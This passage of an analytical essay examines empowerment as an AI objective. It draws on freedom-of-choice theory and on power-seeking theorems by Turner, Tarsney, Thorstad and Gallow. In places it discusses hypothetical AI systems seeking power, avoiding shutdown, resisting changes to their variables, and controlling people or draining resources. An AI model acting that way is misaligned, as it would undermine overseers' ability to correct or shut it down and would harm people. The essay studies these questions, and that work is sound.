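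A state from which the agent can bring about a million outcomes still has lower empowerment under some sensor than a state with only two, if one of those two is not among the million. The workshop has higher empowerment than the corridor under a sensor that reports only whether one particular lamp has changed, but lower empowerment under one that reports only whether the agent is at the corridor's far end.

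Being beside the pushable box isn't better under every choice of sensor either. An agent there can bring about more arrangements than an agent ten cells away, but the distant agent can reach some cells that the nearby one can't reach in time. If the sensor reports only whether the agent has reached one of those cells, the distant position has higher empowerment.

In a maze, the cell next to a dead end has at least as much empowerment as the dead end under every sensor and at every horizon, provided the agent can stay put, can retrace any step, and changes nothing but its position. Every route out of the dead end passes through that neighbouring cell, so if the agent can reach any other cell in five steps from the dead end, it can reach it in four from the neighbouring cell and then wait. From the neighbouring cell, it can also step into the dead end itself.

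This guarantee disappears if the world keeps a record of the agent's movements. Suppose an odometer counts each move between cells. From the dead end, the agent can reach a cell five moves away with the odometer at five. From the neighbouring cell, reaching that cell takes four moves, or six with a detour, but never five, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of moves. If the sensor detects only whether the agent is in that cell with a count of five, empowerment is higher at the dead end. The more traces an action leaves, the less often the outcomes reachable from one state include all those reachable from another.

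### The same test with noise

In a noisy world, each action gives a probability distribution over final states. If each action's distribution at state y is a mixture of the distributions available at state x, then x scores at least as high as y under every sensor. The agent at x could imitate any action at y by choosing randomly among its own actions with the right weights. By the data processing inequality, adding this random step can't increase the information that passes from the agent's choice to the sensor. This holds however the sensor groups the final states.

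For example, suppose a button at x sets a lamp to the chosen position 90% of the time, while a worn button at y does so only 70% of the time. Pressing "on" at y gives the same odds as pressing "on" at x with probability 75% and "off" at x with probability 25%, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The agent has 0.53 bits of control over the lamp at x and 0.12 bits at y.

Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that randomising the input to one channel can reproduce another exactly when this mixture condition holds. Nasser also gives an equivalent test, which fixes the rule for decoding messages and compares how often each channel delivers them correctly. Capacity differs from this test because it allows the best decoding rule for each channel. The mixture condition is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for x to score at least as high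 as y under every sensor. For instance, if all the actions at y have the same distribution, y scores zero, so x scores at least as high even when no mixture at x matches that distribution.

### Death, confinement and absolute power

Death scores zero under every choice of variables because, as in the lava experiments, a dead agent's actions can't affect any sensor.

Total confinement scores zero for the same reason, but a prisoner who can flip a light switch still has some control. If the sensor detects only the state of that switch, the prisoner has one bit of empowerment, while a free person too far away to reach the switch has none.

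Empowerment never scores death above survival, but with some sensors it can score them equally. An agent scored only on the lamps has zero bits in the corridor if the workshop is beyond its horizon, the same as if it were dead. The objective then gives it no reason to avoid lava, and an agent that breaks ties at random might walk into it.

At the other extreme, an agent that can bring about every possible outcome scores at least as high as any other agent under every sensor, because its set of outcomes contains every other agent's set. Most real choices fall between these extremes, opening some possibilities and closing others. Neither option's set of outcomes then contains the other's, so which option scores higher can depend on the sensor.

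### Power for an agent whose goals are unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar limit by considering goals instead of sensors. Tarsney tests whether instrumental convergence, on which Cannell's argument rested, holds for power, using an agent that maximises expected utility but whose goals are unknown. The probability distribution over its possible goals favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

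In Tarsney's basic definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) and at least one more. Since the agent can randomise between strategies, this is the same kind of containment as the mixture condition for noisy channels. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

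On this definition, an agent usually has more power alive than dead. A dead agent faces only one lottery, and Tarsney idealises by supposing that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Without that assumption, an agent might have a goal that only its death would achieve, and would then choose to die. An empowerment-seeker would still never prefer to die, because a single unavoidable outcome provides zero bits of empowerment, however good it is.

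Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. With four possible outcomes, the proof compares these two positions:

- With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
- With a boost, the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

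An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes one prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Whether an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the veto or the boost depends on how common each type of agent is.

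Empowerment favours the veto, which is worth log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits if the sensor distinguishes all four outcomes, while the boost is worth 0.21. Checking every way of grouping the four outcomes shows that the boost never scores higher, although the two tie when the sensor sorts the outcomes into two pairs. An empowerment-seeker would therefore never prefer the boost, but the hard-to-please agent would be better off with it. So even when one option scores at least as high as another under every sensor, an agent with a particular goal can have good reason to choose the other.

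Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception in Tarsney's ranking. Every expected-utility maximiser finds it at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument for power-seeking is more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices.

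These results assume a given list of outcomes, and dividing the outcomes differently can change the prediction. Suppose Tarsney's agent must choose between the corridor, with 16 outcomes, and the workshop, with eight others. If there are no ties, each of the 24 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it chooses the corridor with probability 16/24, or 67%. If each lamp has ten levels and each pattern counts as a separate outcome, the workshop has 1,000 outcomes, and the agent chooses it with probability 1,000/1,016, or 98%.

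### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists and philosophers had already met this problem when they tried to measure freedom. They wanted to know when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
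- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one, doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that these axioms allow only one ranking, by the number of options. Walking alone and cycling alone give equal freedom, so adding a bus to each means {walk, bus} gives as much freedom as {cycle, bus}. A bus alone and a train alone are also equal, so adding cycling to each makes {cycle, bus} equal to {cycle, train}. {walk, bus} is therefore equal to {cycle, train}, although they have no option in common. Repeating such swaps shows that all sets of the same size give equal freedom. A larger set contains a subset the size of the smaller one plus at least one more option, so it gives more freedom.

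Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, concludes that the axiom treating all single options alike matters most. If a second option may leave freedom unchanged instead of increasing it, the axioms allow one more ranking, in which all sets are equal. If the ranking also must stay the same only when shared options are added, and not when they are removed, the axioms allow counting options up to some limit, after which more options make no difference.

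In a deterministic world, empowerment follows the same counting rule, with distinguishable sensor readings as the options. The theorem therefore gives some support to counting once someone has chosen the sensor, but it gives no basis for choosing one, because Pattanaik and Xu started with a list of options, just as Tarsney started with a list of outcomes.

The main alternative to counting ranks one set as giving more freedom than another only if it contains the other. Foster calls the arbitrariness of counting "profound", but points out that containment leaves too many pairs unranked. Information about preferences makes it possible to rank more of them. If an agent has one known preference ordering, each set can be valued by its best option, which gives every pair a ranking. If the agent could have any preferences, and one set ranks higher only when it does so under all of them, the ranking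 is the same as containment.

### When two options are really one

According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, Pattanaik and Xu regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility theorem rather than a reason to measure freedom by counting options. They thought the counting rule was so naive that at least one of the axioms behind it should be rejected. In their example, the axioms imply that a train alone and a blue car alone give equal freedom, and that adding a red car to each keeps them equal. But a train and a red car seem to offer a wider choice than two cars that differ only in colour.

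Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, call this notion of similarity crude because it doesn't allow for degrees. Where the groups are clear-cut, counting them is the same as using a coarser sensor. A sensor that reports only the type of vehicle gives two different readings for a train and a red car, but only one for two cars. Counting groups also violates the third axiom, since adding the red car breaks the earlier tie.

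Bervoets and Gravel studied a rule that allows degrees of difference and compares sets by their two most dissimilar members. In one of their examples, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, so the rule rates that pair as highly as a set that also includes a bike and a car. They acknowledge that this is counterintuitive, because options between the extremes add nothing to a set's rating.

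Van Hees showed that a natural way of taking distance into account when measuring freedom can contradict itself. Suppose four options lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and each option alone gives the same freedom. Define the distance from an option to a set as its distance to the set's nearest member. Under van Hees's rule, if two sets give equal freedom and a new option is added to both, the set farther from that option gains more freedom. If one set already gives more freedom than the other, it still does after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

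The sets {1} and {4} give equal freedom. Option 3 is farther from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} gives more freedom than {3, 4}. Option 2 is one step from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} gives more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. By symmetry, adding option 2 before option 3 gives the opposite ranking. Van Hees found that measuring distance to the farthest member also leads to a contradiction.

Empowerment with sensor noise allows for degrees of similarity without this contradiction. With the same Gaussian noise everywhere, {1, 3} scores higher than {3, 4} because its positions are easier to tell apart. Adding 2 to both gives {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, which are mirror images and score the same. This breaks van Hees's rule that the higher-scoring set should stay ahead. The scores also depend on the chosen noise level, which determines how far apart two options must be before they count as nearly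 two separate options.

Similarity depends on which features matter, as well as on the choice of scale. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, discusses an example in which someone free to become a baseball pitcher or a poet seems freer than someone free to become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. This seems right because people usually group careers by the kind of life they involve. If people grouped careers by initial letter, "pitcher" and "poet" would be the similar pair.

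The philosopher Ian Carter proposed measuring freedom by how much physical change a person could make to the world. This seems to avoid overcounting near-identical options, since being able to buy another brand of washing powder adds little to what a person can physically do. Robert Sugden objected that this favours a physicist's perspective over a biologist's or an artist's, and that no neutral perspective exists. Garnett adds that the physical measure can miss a difference that matters to people. A list of fifty different wines offers more variety than a list of fifty merlots, but drinking any of them has almost the same further physical effects.

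Garnett nevertheless rejects Sugden's conclusion that nobody can measure freedom in a suitably neutral way. Garnett thinks the reasons for valuing freedom can help us decide how to measure it. One such reason is that alternatives are insurance against being wrong about what is good for us. For someone who prefers a blue car, a train is better insurance than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. Garnett would still give some weight to the number of options, because judgements of variety depend on people's interests and could favour some ways of life over others.

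## Whether any choice of variables is privileged for an AI with no final goal

Garnett's measure of freedom relies on people's reasons for wanting options. An AI with no final goal has no such reasons, so its variables have to be chosen on some other basis. A choice of variables would be privileged if some fact about the agent or the world singled it out, so that designers with different tastes would have to agree on it. Six candidates have some support: the agent's body, the whole state of the world, whichever variables score highest, a boundary found from causes and effects, the interface that training supplies, and usefulness for many goals.

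### The body the agent has

Klyubin and colleagues took their answer from the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. On this view, the right variables are those an agent's own sensors and actuators give it, so the neuron that only the neurosurgeon could observe didn't count towards the patient's empowerment.

The same paper contrasts empowerment with homeostasis, in which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and sugar within limits. Klyubin and colleagues noted that the mechanism of homeostasis is universal, but the variables differ between groups of species because they evolved differently. Empowerment doesn't specify its variables either, and in animals they are determined by evolution, which shapes the body's sensors and actuators.

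If the surgeon in the neurosurgeon example turns a monitor towards the patient, the patient can see whether the neuron fires and gains one bit of empowerment, even though their brain hasn't changed. A program can do the equivalent by opening a log file or connecting to a new tool. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that software agents could also switch bodies, duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills.

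When an AI runs as several copies, it is unclear which actions belong to the agent. Suppose two copies each control one switch, and a lamp is on only when the switches differ. If the first copy's switch is the only actuator variable and the second copy flips its switch at random, the AI has no control over the lamp, which is on half the time whatever the first copy does. If both switches are actuator variables, the AI has one bit of control over it with the same wiring.

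Bostrom suggests that we might tell such agents apart by their final values instead of their bodies or memories, but that doesn't help with an AI that has no final goal.

Someone who thinks the body settles the choice of variables can reply that the agent should judge every proposed change by its current sensors and actuators. This gives a definite answer at each moment, but the answer depends on which sensors and actuators the agent started with. As with the box sensor on the grid, its existing readings may give it no reason to add a sensor for something new. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of biological agency, treats rebuilding one's own variables, effectors and norms as the mark of an open-ended agent. An organism that does this still has to stay alive, which limits what it can become. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values come from this need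 of living things to keep producing and repairing themselves, and that language models don't have this need.

### The whole state of the world

Scoring everything avoids leaving out something important. But it still requires choosing a resolution, as the corridor and workshop examples showed, and the obvious choice, perfect detail, doesn't work.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, distinguishes "small world" decisions, whose outcomes leave out relevant information, from "grand world" decisions, whose outcomes record at least which choice the agent made. Gallow argues that real agents face grand-world decisions. If outcomes record every choice, no two action sequences can share an outcome. Measuring empowerment over the whole world in perfect detail then gives the same value as measuring it over a log of the agent's own actions. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of five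 steps gets 11.61 bits wherever its commands keep working.

Empowerment still varies between states, because death removes outcomes. If one of the five first moves is fatal and no later move is, the agent has 4 × 625 + 1 = 2,501 outcomes, or 11.29 bits. It would therefore avoid states near the fatal move. But it would have no preference between an open field and a prison cell if each attempt to walk through the cell wall left some trace.

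Natural noise might set the resolution of the variables, since heat and friction soon erase the faintest traces of an action. But other traces last, such as footprints and files. An agent scored on every surviving trace would have more empowerment on mud than on rock, because its steps leave more lasting marks in mud. Even though physics would set the resolution, the agent's preference for mud would have little to do with control in any ordinary sense.

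No agent could compute the full score. Heylighen, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, argues that interacting variables produce more combinations than any physical computer could evaluate. Three hundred switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An agent therefore has to sample or compress the outcomes, as the block-world agents did with their 1,000 random sequences, and any method of doing this detects some differences more readily than others.

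### The variables with the highest score

Another option is to choose the variables that maximize empowerment, but this fails because a log of the agent's own actions gives at least as much empowerment as any other sensor. The option is appealing for an AI with no final goal because it needs no criterion beyond the objective itself. Klyubin and colleagues applied a similar idea to evolution, which they expected empowerment to push towards using every available channel between actuators and sensors, including new ones as they appeared.

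A related measure has the same weakness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance we can predict its behaviour if we assume it pursues some goal over a given set of variables. Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that always goes towards it scores one bit, a mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. But if the variables include the mouse's own moves, every deterministic policy gets the top score, since there is always some goal that amounts to making exactly those moves. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's actions out of the variables, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness over its own text would not be very informative.

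The same exclusion would help a rule that maximises empowerment, but applying it requires distinguishing a record of an action from an effect of it. A diary entry, a database field and a footprint are each both a record and an effect, so someone has to draw a boundary between the agent and the world before excluding anything.

### A boundary found from causes and effects

Causal experiments might find the boundary between an agent and its environment without relying on anyone's preferences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

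Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but 25% of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.7 by choosing right and 0.3 by choosing left. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left, and this change in behavior identifies the move as a decision.

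The experimenters also cut causal links to find what the mouse is after. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so it stops responding to them once they cut that link. It still responds to changes in what determines whether it gets the cheese, even when nothing else depends on the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the cheese as the mouse's utility and its position as a means of getting it.

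The procedure identifies decision and utility variables, which could serve as the actuator and sensor variables for empowerment, but it does so by measuring what an existing agent already responds to. Before an AI has an objective, there is no response to measure, so the procedure can't determine which objective the AI should have.

The procedure's results also depend on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues give a more practical example from actor-critic training, where one component chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser but equally accurate model contains only one.

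*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is general. It divides agency into having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs, and argues that each requires an arbitrary prior commitment. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless we add a principle that rules out such goals. The boundary of a neural-network agent could enclose all its layers and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. For empowerment, the generator could be one of the actuators if it is inside the boundary, but would be a source of noise if it is outside.

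Statistics alone don't determine the agent's boundary either. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside it statistically independent of everything outside. Abel and colleagues mention it as one way to define a boundary, and separately borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick. To apply the definition to that example, suppose influence runs in a chain from brain to hand to stick to pavement. The hand is then a blanket around the brain, and the stick is a blanket around the brain and hand. Both fit the definition exactly, but the sensor readings are pressures on the palm if the hand is the boundary and bumps at the tip of the stick if the stick is.

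Some frames can be better than others even if we always need one. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful, for instance for predicting it. Kenton and colleagues add practical rules: modellers should know how to measure and change each variable, its values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no variable's value should rule out a value of another. These rules exclude many bad models. But Kenton and colleagues first advise choosing aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with", and an AI with no final goal has no concerns of its own, so the choice would depend on the modeller's concerns.

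### The interface and reward that training supplies

A trained AI already has inputs, outputs and often a reward signal. These come from its history, much as an animal's eyes come from its evolution, and nobody has to justify them afterwards.

Kenton and colleagues give a reason to look to training. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Similarly, a policy frozen after training usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining would produce a new policy, so by their definition the agent is the training process and generally not the frozen policy.

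The interface is still a poor guide to which variables should count. In the customer-service test, it included error messages, which raised the scores of agents that accomplished nothing. The reward signal is narrower, but an agent seeking empowerment over it would value being able to lose a game. An agent that can win or lose at will has one bit of control over its reward, while an agent that always wins has none. If designers have the AI raise its reward instead, they have given it a goal.

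An AI may also learn to optimise something other than what its training rewards. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the function that training rewards from the functions a system learns to optimise internally, which can be much more complicated. An AI's interface shows which signals it could respond to, but not which ones it has learned to value controlling.

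Heylighen goes further and argues that language models produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts. On that account, the interface reflects the users' purposes. This describes a model that answers requests, but a program trained to raise its own empowerment, as the kicking ant was, would have an objective before anyone typed a prompt. Training can explain where an AI's variables came from, but it doesn't show that using others would have been a mistake in a different training run.

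### Usefulness for many goals

The remaining candidate is what any agent would want, regardless of its history. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to have certain "basic drives" unless designers counteracted them. Bostrom's own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Time, space, matter and free energy can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough to convert them. If that is right, designers could choose variables such as energy and computing power without favouring any particular goal.

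Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into mathematics. They imagine drawing a reward function R at random and asking how well the best possible policy would do from state s. Their measure is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R would earn from s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for merely starting there.

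Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of *k* states in one step and stay there. POWER is then the average size of the largest of *k* random numbers, which is *k*/(*k* + 1):

| States within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |

Both measures rise as more states come within reach, but POWER levels off because a hundredth option is rarely much better than the best of the other 99.

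The result depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the shutdown state can be rewarded, shutdown has the most POWER. They therefore take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and ask which action is best in most of the resulting versions. In many environments, keeping options open is best in at least half of the versions.

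*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the example of a small environment in which the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. It proves that, for an agent whose objective is its average reward, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the ways to rearrange rewards among the four states, because shutdown is the best state in only a quarter of them.

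### Counting goals brings back the choice

That fraction depends on counting shutdown as one state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three resting places elsewhere, the best state to settle in is in Dreamland in 97% of the rearrangements. The theorem that predicted the agent would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will enter Dreamland, where it is effectively shut down.

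Thorstad poses a dilemma. Either the prediction is right and designers can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible AI would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Empowerment has the same problem, since Dreamland's empowerment is log₂ 97, or 6.60 bits, if the sensor distinguishes its states and zero if it doesn't. A distribution over goals that gave similar states similar rewards would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to decide which states are similar. Averaging over goals therefore still depends on a choice of variables, which is made in choosing the list of states and the distribution over goals.

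Gallow considered an agent whose desires are random, so that every outcome is equally likely to be wanted and the agent's desire for one outcome gives no information about its desire for any other. Such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and making choices that lead to more choices. A game with ten prizes illustrates the third bias. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Given any two prizes, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so in the simplest case it waits with probability 90%.

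None of these biases favours survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if it lives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. A pure empowerment-seeker would also play if only choices within the game count, since the safe option leads to zero bits, while roulette gives a 5/6 chance of another one-bit choice, for an expected 0.83 bits.

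A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that the analysis had missed how convergence works. Suppose an agent has a million steps in which to adjust a world described by a thousand numbers, and improving its technology early makes every later adjustment ten times larger. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to suit a random desire, almost all the best plans could still begin by improving technology. Gallow agreed that there are more such plans but thought their results might be less predictable, and did not know which effect would matter more. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still relies on convergence to predict behaviour without assuming particular values, although it cites Gallow's argument as an opposing view.

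Thorstad also objects that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the law also matter. This objection is weaker against an AI that values only control, because such an AI has nothing else to weigh against a gain in empowerment. It would pursue whatever raised its empowerment score, whether or not most other agents would.

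### Whether choosing the variables supplies a purpose

None of the six candidates selects a complete set of variables by itself. One conclusion is that pure control is an underspecified objective, and that whoever chooses the variables gives the AI its purpose.

This conclusion holds only if reasonable choices of variables lead to different rankings of the options an AI will actually face. The reachability result shows that for almost any preference, some sensor will reverse it, but many of those sensors are contrived, such as one that detects only a single arrangement of lamps. The stronger evidence is that ordinary choices, such as an agent's own position and whether it has a neighbour, also produce different rankings.

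An AI that maximizes empowerment lacks a final goal only in the sense that it has no preferred state for the variables it controls. Suppose the sensor variable is whether a lamp is on. An AI that wants the lamp on will switch it on and might welcome wiring that keeps it on forever. An AI that wants control of the lamp has no preference about whether it is on now, but would resist the wiring, which would reduce its empowerment over the lamp from one bit to zero. Choosing the lamp as the sensor variable determines what this second AI tries to keep within its power, but not how it uses that power. Control of the lamp is still its final goal, because it pursues that control for its own sake.

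An observer might struggle to tell the two kinds of AI apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are linked to a target only through intermediate variables, its behaviour looks at least as directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, if an AI's decisions today affect a project next week only through its stored energy, the AI will seem to be pursuing energy at least as much as the project. Researchers might not learn which it was pursuing until it either spent the energy or kept it.

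### Whether long horizons make the choice unimportant

One could instead conclude that the choice of variables hardly matters for risk, because over a long horizon most choices converge on rewarding survival, energy and computing power. Cannell used the same convergence to argue for empowering people.

A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose one robot uses one unit of energy to move one cell on an open grid, and another uses one unit to switch on one of ten lamps within its reach. A third robot's only sensor is a log of five commands, each chosen from five options, and writing to the log uses no energy.

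| Energy available | Own position scored | Ten lamps scored | Log of commands scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 61 outcomes (5.93 bits) | 638 (9.32 bits) | 3,125 (11.61 bits) |
| 10 units | 221 (7.79) | 1,024 (10.00) | 3,125 (11.61) |
| 20 units | 841 (9.72) | 1,024 (10.00) | 3,125 (11.61) |

The first two robots both gain from energy, although they use it for different purposes. The second stops gaining at ten units, and the third never gains. More generally, if an agent can discard extra energy without leaving a trace, having that energy never lowers its empowerment under any sensor, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. Fetching the energy may lower empowerment, however, since it takes time and may put other outcomes out of reach.

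An AI might benefit from more resources even when its empowerment is close to the maximum its sensors and actuators allow. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend further resources on rechecking its count, if it had nothing better to do with them. An AI that controls one switch could similarly spend resources on making the switch more reliable. If the switch works 99% of the time, the AI has 0.92 bits of empowerment. Raising the reliability to 99.99% would increase its empowerment to 0.999 bits. The gain is small, but an AI that seeks only empowerment has no other use for the resources.

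The long-horizon argument works only if the scored outcomes depend on general resources, which the log of commands does not. The agent must also still be able to gain or lose control, and its horizon must not be so long that collecting resources later would do just as well. Finally, it must be able to get the resources without giving up too much. Bostrom grants that agents without advanced technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile, which fits Tarsney's result about near-absolute power.

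Even if all this holds, it concerns only what an AI acquires, and the risk also depends on what it uses up. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe and cares about the state of some regions but not others. The agent drains the regions it is indifferent to whenever it can use their resources better elsewhere. An empowerment-seeker would drain the regions outside its sensor variables, so two such AIs with different sensor variables could want the same amount of energy but take it from different places.

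The sensor variables may or may not include people's behaviour. If they don't, people matter to the AI only insofar as they help or hinder it. Gallow notes that a future without people might contain fewer choices for an AI to make, since other agents tend to force more decisions. If the variables do include people's behaviour, the AI would have a reason to keep people around and also a reason to control them. The dangers differ between the two cases, so the long-horizon argument can support a general worry about acquisition, but it doesn't show that the choice of variables is unimportant.

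### An arbitrary choice still defines an objective

An AI without a further purpose is possible even though no choice of variables is privileged. Once training has settled on some variables, the formula gives every state a score, however poor the reasons for choosing those variables. The simulated ants had definite objectives because researchers had specified a list of variables. Bostrom holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, and control over an arbitrary list of variables is one such goal. His claim concerns only what is possible, not how easily training would produce an AI with that goal.

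Heylighen would object that separating intelligence from values leaves an agent with too many possibilities to search. This is a serious problem for an agent that tries to evaluate every consequence, but an agent with a short list of variables has fewer outcomes to distinguish and can sample them. An arbitrary choice of variables simplifies the calculation in the same way as a sensible one.

Whether such a choice of variables would last depends on how the agent plans. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, and Gallow finds a bias in that direction even for random desires. In Gallow's simple case, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose the better of two outcomes, while one that changes them is sure to get a particular third outcome. If the outcomes are valued at random, the better of the two beats the third about two times in three. But empowerment measures what an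 agent could do, whatever controller it has. Replacing the agent's list of variables would therefore leave its present score unchanged, and an agent that follows the greedy rule would have no reason to resist. An agent that predicted its own later behaviour and summed the empowerment it expected along the way would have a reason, because with a new list it might give up control of the things it now scores.

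How likely training is to produce such an agent, and with which variables, is an empirical question. Thorstad criticises power-seeking theorems for assuming almost nothing about designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Counting every possible list of variables would be uninformative for the same reason. Researchers could instead test a trained system by changing what its actions do, letting it relearn, and seeing which changes lead it to behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure can be misleadingly low if a system is directed towards something nobody thought to measure. They hope to apply it to goals defined over a neural network's hidden states, which could reveal variables not on any designer's list.
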